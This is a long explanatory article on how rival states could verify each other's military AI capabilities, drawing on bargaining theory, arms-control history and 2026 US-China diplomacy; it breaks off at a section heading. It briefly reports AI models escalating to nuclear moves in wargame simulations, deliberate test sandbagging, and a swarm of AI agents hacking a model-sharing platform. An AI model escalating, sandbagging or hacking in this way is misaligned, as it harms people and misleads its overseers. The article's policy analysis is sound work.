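# Mutual verification of military AI capabilities between rival states

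## What rival states need to know about each other's military AI

Mutual verification is the practice of rival states checking each other's claims about their armed forces. The United States and the Soviet Union developed it during the Cold War for objects that were large and slow to change. A satellite photograph of missile silos stays accurate for months or years, because digging another silo is slow and easy to see. Satellite photographs show little about military artificial intelligence (AI), because a trained AI model is a file of numbers. A model with 100 billion numbers, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, and a link of ten gigabits per second can send it to another building or country in under three minutes. Its owner can also improve it overnight without visibly changing the building that houses it.

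Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer goes through a huge body of data and adjusts them slightly after each error. Running the model afterwards means calculating an output from an input while the weights stay fixed. Both use compute, meaning chips and the time they run. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute at once, while running it takes far less per answer, and the owner can spread that work over many sites.

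Governments need to estimate a rival's strength before they can decide how much to arm, whom to ally with and when to back down. In the bargaining theory of war, disagreement about who would win is one reason states fight. Simulations also give governments reason to ask how a rival's AI systems would behave in a crisis, although they are weak evidence about any system in military service. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five commercial language models play national leaders in simulations. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally produced violent or even nuclear moves. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from twelve newer models, and better reasoning did not help.

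### Four parts of military strength

Fielded weapons are the easiest part for outsiders to observe. States monitor them with satellites, signals interception and other methods that don't require the observed state's cooperation, known as national technical means. The results are good enough for private researchers to publish totals. *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates of roughly 410 nuclear warheads for China in 2023 and about 5,420 for Russia in March 2026. These estimates are imprecise, but an error of a hundred warheads either way would not change which arsenal is larger.

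Inspectors could sometimes take measurements when a photograph was not enough. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so experts built a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, generalize from this case that arms control has relied on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat and compare with an objective standard.

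The software that runs the weapons does not emit neutrons that inspectors could detect, as a nuclear warhead does. Two drones with identical airframes can have very different capabilities, depending on the program that picks out targets or coordinates the swarm. Defence contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically. An observer who watches an exercise, intercepts some of the traffic or takes apart a captured drone learns only how one version behaved at one time, and the next update may make that knowledge worthless. Even if the rival handed over the software, that would not settle what it can do. Interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into components that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that it cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept as conclusive.

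The models behind planning and cyber operations are harder to observe, because they sit in data centres and have no military exterior. The Pentagon has published its strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. AI is central to the part named "make sense", which is meant to process incoming information fast enough to help a commander decide. How well that part works is much harder to establish. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring the programme's progress. Foreign intelligence services have less access than these auditors, so they are unlikely to have a better way to measure it.

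Outsiders often learn of a cyber capability only when it is used. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the US company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* counts the attack among the unprecedented incidents of that summer. Outsiders learned something about what such agents could do from the attack itself.

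Commercial models reveal something about a rival's capabilities, since anyone can test a model that is on sale. On benchmark scores, the best Chinese models trailed their US rivals by about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in October, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Even if the figures are only roughly right, a gap that shrinks this much within a year means any estimate will soon be out of date. The figures also set no upper limit on what either state has, because a military may hold models that nobody sells.

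A rival's industrial capacity to build more is easy to find but hard to interpret. Factories, power stations and data centres are too large to miss, but their exteriors don't show what they will produce next year. Plants that make no weapons now but could switch to making them add to a state's strength in a long war, yet no inventory of arms includes them. The same chips can run a chatbot or a hacking tool, and a rival can rent computing power on chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. It also quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as judging that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. A government that looked only at chips would therefore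 rate China well behind, even though benchmark scores alone would suggest it was nearly level.

### Capability and compliance

Compliance verification establishes whether a state is keeping to an agreed rule or limit, while capability verification establishes what its forces or systems can do, whether or not any agreement restricts them. In both, the state making a claim about itself is the prover, and the state checking it is the verifier.

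With missiles, checking that a rival is keeping to a limit overlaps with assessing its strength, which is probably why people confuse the two. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors who counted them to check the limit also learned a good deal about the other side's strength, which depends in large part on numbers. But they could use the neutron detector only to check whether a missile was the banned type, not to learn how accurately it would fly.

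The overlap is smaller for AI. Suppose two states agree never to train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, and inspectors confirm that one data centre stayed below the limit. The verifier knows the maximum compute used there, but not how good the resulting model is, because two teams can get very different results from the same chips. It has also learned nothing about any model that the prover trained elsewhere or copied from somebody.

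States may also be tempted to misstate their capabilities in either direction. A state under a limit has a reason to understate what it holds, while one that wants to deter an attack may prefer to overstate it. A state planning a surprise might make its model fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. A procedure that is good at finding hidden capabilities above a limit may fail to detect exaggerated claims.

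Most published work on verifying AI concerns compliance. Fujimoto and Benz, for example, define military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit the development and deployment of dangerous military applications. Some results also help verify capability. A reliable count of a rival's chips gives an upper bound on what it could have trained, and a method that proves which model produced an answer can support checks of either compliance or capability. A check that only shows whether a state exceeded a limit is informative about capability only if the limit applies to an ability, such as a maximum score on an agreed test.

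One of two transferable methods that come up repeatedly is the cryptographic commitment, which commits the prover to a specific model without revealing it. The prover runs the model's weights through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code (64 characters in one common version), and gives the verifier the code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody can in practice work out the weights from the code or construct another model with the same code. When the prover later presents a model for testing, equipment that both sides trust can compute its code and check it against the original.

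Attestation checks how the model was run. A chip or program that holds a secret key signs a statement, for instance that the model with this code received this input and gave this output, and the verifier checks the signature with a matching public key. The statement is reliable only if the key stays secret and whoever built the chip is honest. With both methods, the verifier can be confident that the model is the same one as last month and that it ran as claimed, but neither method measures how capable it is. Measuring that still depends on the test the two sides chose, and the prover may keep a more capable model elsewhere.

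### Where diplomacy stands

Diplomacy between the great powers provides neither kind of check on military AI, and weaker checks on nuclear weapons than it used to. New START expired in February 2026. Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, but Beijing has far fewer with Moscow and barely any with Washington, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Trump, who had hoped for talks on cutting arsenals, told Reuters afterwards that an agreed limit would be very hard to negotiate.

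In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Neither includes verification or enforcement. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary exchanges that set no limits on forces. According to the analysis, the great powers have little appetite for anything stronger.

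Many details of the channel are undecided. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an "incident", and who would sit at each end of the line. In a discouraging precedent, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

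Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen summit that no major military operation should start without human involvement. China's own account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such monitoring would show who gives the orders, but not how strong either side's AI is. After the trip, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

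The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Whether the delegations met, and what they agreed if they did, is unconfirmed. The expected agenda did not include capability verification. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview from a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, lists common grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents and a wider international discussion of AI governance. Bessent expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before their release. This comes closest to capability verification, but it would show each side how the other tests its models without revealing the results. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said in October that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, partly because the data for such negotiations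 do not exist.

There are four main positions on whether and how rival states should verify each other's military AI capabilities. Some hold that verification would reveal too much to be worthwhile. Others would count what can still be counted, from chips and power supply to weapons and factories. A third group would use cryptography and closed test facilities to prove capability without revealing the model. A fourth would have states show their strength and share information without verification. The choice between these positions depends on six disputed questions. Three are historical: how well the West estimated Soviet military spending and economic capacity, whether inspectors could find hidden weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq, and whether rivals kept to the transparency they negotiated under the Open Skies treaty and the Vienna Document. The other three are about AI more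 directly: whether a verified test result predicts performance in war, how long such a result stays true, and whether rivals could trust an AI inspector they built together.

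## How hidden strength affects deterrence and balancing

Rival states need to verify each other's strength only if not knowing it does real harm. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of that harm in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War takes lives and money whoever wins, so two governments that could foresee the result would both do better to agree on it in advance without fighting. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why they sometimes fail to. A state may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, along with reasons to misrepresent it. Or the states may face a commitment problem, where both prefer a deal to war but one would have good reason to break it later.

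### The range of acceptable deals

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as a territory. A's share is a number between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. War costs cA for A and cB for B, measured as fractions of the territory's value. On average, fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A will accept any share larger than p − cA, and B will concede any share smaller than p + cB, so both prefer any division between those two numbers to war.

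The range exists if leaders don't prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same value, and if the two sides can divide what they dispute. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold, because states that can't split a territory can pay compensation or trade favours on other issues.

Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.7 and that each side would lose 0.05 of the value of what they dispute by fighting. If both know this, any share for A between 0.65 and 0.75 leaves both better off than war. But if B believes that A's chance is only 0.5, B will concede at most 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, while A, which knows its own strength, demands at least 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. No division satisfies both, because their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.2 and their combined losses from war are only 0.1. The same is true whenever A rates its own chances higher than B does by more than the combined losses.

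A settlement would have been possible if both sides had expected war to be more destructive. With expected losses of 0.15 each, A would settle for 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.65, even though B is just as wrong about A's strength as before. Hidden AI capabilities might therefore matter less between nuclear powers than between other states. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most tasks, would not free nuclear-armed states from the threat of mutual destruction. His reasons are that an attacker could never test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, randomized movements and systems cut off from any network.

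If Fearon is right, an all-out war would still be so destructive that even large errors about AI leave room for a deal. The argument is weaker for a blockade or a cyber campaign, where each side may expect to limit the damage. It also depends on leaders sharing his view of the technology. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a government might attack because it fears that a rival is about to acquire a disarming first strike, even if no such strike is possible.

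### Why a strong state cannot simply say so

In the worked example, A and B would both gain if B learned A's true strength. B also has reason to doubt its estimate, since it knows that A knows more about A's forces. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a war between rational states, and that an explanation must also include what stops them from sharing what they know.

B's estimate of 0.5 could arise because B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. If a strong A announced its strength and B believed it, B would concede up to 0.75, whereas it would concede at most 0.35 to an opponent it knew to be weak. A weak A therefore has an incentive to make the same announcement, so B learns nothing from it. Fearon proves a general version of this result. In his model, if a state loses nothing by making a statement, the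 statement changes neither the other side's demands nor the risk of war.

B can then rationally choose to risk a war. Suppose it can make one final offer. An offer of 0.65 would satisfy A whether A is strong or weak, and B would keep 0.35. An offer of 0.25 would satisfy only a weak A. B would keep 0.75 if A is weak and get an average of 0.25 from fighting if A is strong. Since the two are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.5 to B on average. B therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war half the time.

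A could prove its strength, but the proof may destroy the advantage it demonstrates. Suppose A's edge comes from an AI system that has found a flaw in B's air-defence software. Once A shows B the flaw, B repairs it, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The two sides can now agree on a share for A between 0.45 and 0.55, but A could have expected 0.65 by keeping the flaw secret and going to war. This conflict between proving a claim and keeping a rival's weakness secret is the transparency-security tradeoff. It is probably sharper for software than for any earlier kind of weapon, because a rival can often fix the weakness quickly once it knows where to look, whereas a tank division loses much less of its value when a rival counts it.

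Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates of victory added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew better than any European power how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. It had repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the tsar thought Japan was too weak to dare attack and made no real concessions. Japan could not correct him because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

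Fearon lists several ways a state can make a claim credible: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. Each involves some sacrifice or risk, and a signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to send it. Building weapons works as a signal when the rival can see them, but software is hard to see even when the data centre that runs it is in plain view. Mobilization and public threats remain available, but both can make war more likely. Fearon notes that, as a last resort, a state may fight to show how strong it is.

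*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) extends the standard crisis model by letting a threatened state realign its alliances, build arms, mobilize or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. In this model, statements that carry no direct penalty can still change what states believe about each other's intentions. A plausible reason is that a hostile statement may provoke the other side into arming, which harms the state that made it. The finding is about intentions, though, so a state's boasts about the quality of its software remain as hard to believe as before.

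Even if verification disclosed every relevant fact, some disagreements about military strength would remain. Fearon distinguishes disagreements caused by private information from those caused by emotional bias or by the complexity of war, which can lead analysts to make different forecasts from the same facts. Two governments could see identical test results for a planning model and disagree about how many battles it would help win.

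### Balancing against power that nobody can read

States balance against a powerful rival by arming themselves or forming alliances. They can respond only to the strength they perceive, so a hidden capability deters nobody until someone suspects it exists. In the worked example, B underestimates A, so it has too little reason to arm or look for allies, and it also offers too little in negotiations. If B instead overestimated A's chance of winning at 0.9, it would concede up to 0.95 to an opponent that would have settled for 0.65. B might arm heavily rather than concede that much. A would see the new weapons but not the mistaken estimate behind them, and could reasonably take them as a sign of hostility.

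Both errors are easy to make with military AI, since chip production and benchmark scores give such different pictures of China's strength. Alliances add to the difficulty, because several governments have to agree on how large the threat is before they will share the cost of meeting it. Satellite photographs of a missile field can persuade a sceptical ally, but an intelligence estimate of a rival's targeting software is much harder to demonstrate, and sharing the evidence may expose the source. Allies of the stronger state can be better informed than its enemies. For example, Britain, which had recently allied with Japan, judged Japanese forces more accurately in 1904 than other European powers did.

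The most dangerous response to an expected shift in power is a preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon treats this as a commitment problem. Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a territory that yields an income of 1 each year, and that both value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so that holding the whole territory forever is worth 10. B has an even chance of winning a war today but only a 0.3 chance from next year, and a war costs it 1 in either case. Attacking now is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 to B. If B waits, the most that A can offer it this year is the entire income, worth 1. From next year a war would be worth only 3 − 1 = 2 to B, so A can cut B's share of the income to a fifth, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting is worth at most 2.8 to B, so B attacks now.

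A would gladly promise to be more generous next year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Both sides knew everything relevant in this example, so better information would not have prevented the war. Had B not known about A's coming advantage, an inspection that revealed it might even have started the war. Fearon suggests that the rising state could avoid this problem by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. With AI, that could mean surrendering chips or sharing a model, and B would need some way to check that A had not kept a better model.

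Weapons that depend on surprise create a similar problem. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first and 0.4 if B did, and that each side again loses 0.05 by fighting. A will refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.55, and B only if A's share is at most 0.45. No peaceful division is stable, even though both sides know all the numbers. Cyber weapons that work once, against flaws the defender hasn't found, could create such a first-strike advantage. Fearon doubts that these advantages have often been large enough to cause war by themselves. He thinks they more often shrink the range of possible deals, which leaves less room for errors about strength.

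Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, are more optimistic about transparency. They observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even if the state was not arming.

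Their result holds if the shift in power is a choice that a threat can prevent, which is only partly true of military AI. A government decides whether to build a targeting system, and a rival that could watch the project might deter it. But commercial firms keep improving the underlying models for their own customers, and a threat of war is unlikely to make them stop. The growth in a state's strength that comes from ordinary commerce is closer to Fearon's version of the problem, in which seeing the shift does not prevent it. The same distinction applies to civilian factories. They grow mostly for economic reasons, but converting them to arms production is a decision that outsiders can watch for.

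Uncertainty about future power can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate the change from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than standard models predict. A government that isn't sure its rival will pull ahead has a weaker reason to attack now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems, more than private information, make pre-emptive war a serious risk as one state approaches superintelligence. The two works differ mainly over how clearly states will see the shift coming, and the fast, uneven progress of AI since 2024 suggests that they may not see it clearly.

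### When ambiguity keeps the peace

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, construct a game in which doubt about a rival's weapons can help both sides, although the usual case for inspections assumes that such doubt is harmful. A large power with advanced weapons faces a small power that has none but can pay to try to acquire them. Inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, can reveal whether the attempt succeeded, but the small power may refuse to admit them. The large power's leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always attacks, or an opportunist who attacks if the small power is unarmed and usually holds back if it is armed.

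With full disclosure, an unarmed small power has to fear the opportunist, so it has a strong incentive to arm. If it can refuse inspections, the opportunist has to consider that it might already be armed. This "deterrence by doubt", which Saddam Hussein apparently hoped for in Iraq, gives the small power some of the protection of real weapons without their cost. If the small power therefore decides not to arm, the large power benefits too. But the opportunist sometimes attacks a small power that turns out to be armed, a mistake that inspections would have prevented.

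The result depends on three assumptions. The large power must be unable to promise that it will leave an unarmed opponent alone. Weapons must be cheap enough that the small power would buy them under full disclosure, yet expensive enough that it will forgo them if the large power is left unsure whether it has them. An armed state must also sometimes have a reason not to reveal its weapons. In the model, it fears that displaying them might convince the large power that its leader is reckless and would pass them to terrorists. Without that fear, every armed state would show its weapons, and the large power could conclude that any state that stayed silent was unarmed.

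This model fits the United States and China poorly. Both already have advanced weapons, and both invest in AI largely for commercial reasons, so doubt about military AI is unlikely to persuade either to build less. The model may apply better to a smaller state that can't afford leading AI and would like its enemies to think it might have some.

Ambiguity can also help a state that has more than one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack pre-emptively if it were building up its strength. Revealing its true capacity would provoke one or the other, so the country may prefer to reveal nothing. Whether that works depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. The strategy suits software better than missiles because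 software is harder for intelligence services to observe.

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, conclude that uncertainty about a rival's strength makes peace much harder to guarantee, while uncertainty about its costs of war is relatively harmless. This is narrower than the claim some readers draw from game theory, that uncertainty in general does not raise the risk of war. Their method covers any bargaining procedure that leaves states free to reject a deal, so it does not depend on one assumed sequence of offers.

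The bargaining model helps to explain the difference. If both sides know that A would win with probability 0.5, each does better with an even split than with war, whatever its costs, so they can agree on that split without learning each other's costs. If A's chance might be 0.3 or 0.7, no single division is certain to work, because a strong A would reject any share that B would give an average opponent. Unlike A's hidden costs, which matter only to A, A's hidden strength also affects what B can expect from a war. The published version, *Uncertainty and incentives in crisis bargaining* (2011), finds that the link between uncertainty and war holds even when modellers relax many of their usual assumptions. Since doubts about military AI are mostly doubts about strength, this work supports the case for capability verification.

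None of this makes war likely in any given year. *War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. States constantly keep secrets from each other and rarely fight. Better verification could lower the risk of war, but nobody could identify a particular war it had prevented.

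### Racing under different information

What a state knows about a rival also affects how carefully it develops its own technology. A state in a race can often move faster by skipping safety work, and an accident may then harm both sides. Gan (2026) reports in *Agreements Have a Clock* that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) solved for the safety choices states make in such races, depending on what information they have about national capabilities. They asked how the risk is affected by uncertainty and by the decisiveness of the race (how much depends on winning it).

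Revealing capabilities could make rival states more likely to cut testing short if it shows that the race is close. Either state may conclude that saving a few weeks on testing will decide the outcome, and the temptation grows with the advantage it expects from winning. If disclosure shows a wide gap instead, the leader has time to be careful, although a desperate follower might take more risks to catch up. A state deciding whether to allow inspection would have to guess which of these situations the results would reveal.

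Gan's own model concerns a different problem, an agreement to pause AI development, but it also suggests that close rivals are harder to manage. In his example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, while one with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Deterring the latter from a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan treats these figures as illustrative because they rest on assumed payoffs and an assumed rate at which ideas spread between countries.

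In the AGI volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which danger is greater. Kreps sees it mainly in a long period during which nobody knows how far rivals have got, and argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage replies that speed is the problem, because competitors already cut corners on safety and security. Verified information would help with the danger Kreps describes, but it would help with Brundage's only if the states used it to agree on a slower pace, since a government that knows how close its rival is may just race harder.

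## The case that verification would give away too much

Inspectors who check one claim about a military site usually learn other things too, such as how it is guarded or which supplies are running low. Sceptics of verification argue that this extra knowledge can be worth more to a rival than checking the claim itself. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) turned this argument into a formal theory to explain why states spend so much on their armed forces ($2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of world output) when agreed limits could give them the same balance of power for less.

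Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals struggle to agree on arms limits because access that proves compliance also makes a state easier to attack or outbuild. They call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove it was keeping to a limit by admitting inspectors anywhere, at any time. In their model, if such openness brought no military disadvantage, rivals could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the verifier would see a violation at once and be no worse off than if there had never been an agreement.

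### A floor and a ceiling

An agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the verifier would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose a state would gain 4 by breaking a limit undetected and lose 1 if caught. It has no expected gain from cheating once the verifier has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, because 0.2 × 4 then equals 0.8 × 1. Monitoring with a lower chance of detection does not reassure the verifier.

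Now suppose that the two states have divided a disputed territory equally, and that a war would cost the verifier 5 per cent of the territory's value. Without inspections, the verifier has an even chance of winning. Inspections that raise its chance of detecting a violation by ten percentage points also reveal enough about the prover's defences to raise its chance of winning by one point. When its chance of detection reaches 50 per cent, its chance of winning is 55 per cent, and war is worth 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5 of the territory, the same as its share under the deal. With any more access, it would do better to attack. The ceiling on the chance of detection is therefore 50 per cent, and since the floor is 80 per cent, no level of inspection suits both states.

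If a better procedure halved what inspectors learned about the prover's defences, even complete access would raise the verifier's chance of winning to only 0.55. Any detection rate from 80 to 100 per cent would then work. In Coe and Vaynman's full model, the states can also renegotiate the division, so the ceiling depends partly on how well the prover would do if it expelled the inspectors and armed itself.

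The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor them and the treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to war. Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

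The British had a weakness to hide, not a violation. Inspectors checking compliance would have found that weakness by accident, but verifying capability would have meant looking for it. The tradeoff is therefore likely to be harsher for capability verification than for the arms limits that Coe and Vaynman studied.

They examined three arms races: the one between the world wars, the Cold War, and the contest over Iraq's weapons programmes. Together these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The tradeoff appeared in all three races, but it may not have caused all of that spending, because politics might have prevented some of the deals anyway. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before verification methods matter.

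### Silos, fermenters, data centres and drone software

The gap between the floor and ceiling depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, judging by a technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When military and civilian uses look alike, the verifier needs closer access, which raises the floor. When a technology is widely used, inspectors checking one application will see many others, which lowers the ceiling.

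Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapon technologies and found what they call a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is highly integrated into both the military and the civilian economy. Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 fall into it. States have agreed to almost no limits on these technologies apart from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspection system.

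Missile silos are at the easy end of both scales, but long-range missiles were once harder to verify. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its missiles and its space rockets from similar pads, so the United States demanded inspections during talks on a missile freeze in 1964. Moscow refused. Later the missiles moved into hardened silos, while the space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. By the arms talks of the 1970s, Washington had dropped its demand. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate that stresses the growing physical differences between the two kinds of rocket. Both probably helped, since better satellite images would be of little use if the rockets looked the same.

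A fermenter is hard to verify because it can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the computing clusters that train leading AI models between silos and fermenters in difficulty. Clusters are hard to hide, but one may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checked the size of one training run could also learn how quickly the state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

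Inspecting drone software probably raises much the same problem as inspecting the fermenter. Military drones often look like civilian ones, and inspectors at a civilian drone factory could learn about military models that the agreement does not cover. With AI, Vaynman and Volpe expect the signs of military use to lie deep inside the code, so a verifier would need access to the system's inner workings. AI also has no external test comparable to the neutron detector for missiles. According to Fujimoto and Benz, no method can yet reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. They conclude that AI researchers should develop such methods, but a sceptic would conclude that inspectors must either look inside the system or learn very little.

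The forecast for AI is an extrapolation, because Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI in their 24 cases and left out technologies that only enhance other weapons. Their nuclear case also shows that difficulty in telling civilian from military use does not by itself prevent inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet many states admit inspectors because inspecting nuclear sites reveals little about the rest of their armed forces.

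### How better analysis can shrink the room for agreement

Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but also opportunities to spy. According to Daley, each government's number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, rather than a scientific calculation. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

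Daley thinks that better instruments could widen such a gap in AI rather than close it. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. An analyst with good AI tools could search chip records and power use for an undeclared run. The analyst could also learn from the same records how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are, and might even work out when the next model is due by combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. The inspected state also has to consider what future tools could extract from the data it hands over.

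Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. A state that fears these inferences restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians and officials in the rival state then cite this doubt and demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

Real technical doubts can also serve a political purpose. A state could muffle a nuclear test by conducting it in a large enough cavern, though nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents of a test ban assumed the best conditions for cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, for example about whether a state could split a forbidden training run among several data centres.

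In the example with a floor and a ceiling, better analysis lets the verifier reach an 80 per cent chance of detection with less data. But it also lets the verifier learn more about the prover's defences from whatever data it gets. A deal becomes easier only if detection improves faster than this unintended learning. Daley gives good reasons to worry about the balance but doesn't measure it, so the loop he describes is plausible but not established. He still thinks some monitoring could be worthwhile if both governments want warning of each other's advances.

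### Weapons compared with data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the rating would rise from "very limited" today to "limited" after five years of serious effort. For rules on computation in data centres, it would rise from "no" to "yes" with the same effort.

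Harack and colleagues expect more progress on verifying data centres than weapons because AI depends on specialized chips, which are physical objects that states can count and control. One scheme would add single-purpose verification hardware to data centres. It would also require a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run computations on secret data without exposing it. Weapons are harder to verify because they move around and armed forces use them for sensitive purposes. The researchers judge that this combination of technical limits and political sensitivity makes it extremely difficult to design checks that states would accept.

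The ratings are researchers' judgements, not trial results, though their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. These assumptions allow for developers training large models across many small data centres, algorithms improving quickly, and treaties covering even secret military uses. The ratings also concern compliance, so even with a "yes" for data centres, a verifier would not learn how well the resulting software could guide a missile.

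### Whether Beijing would cheat

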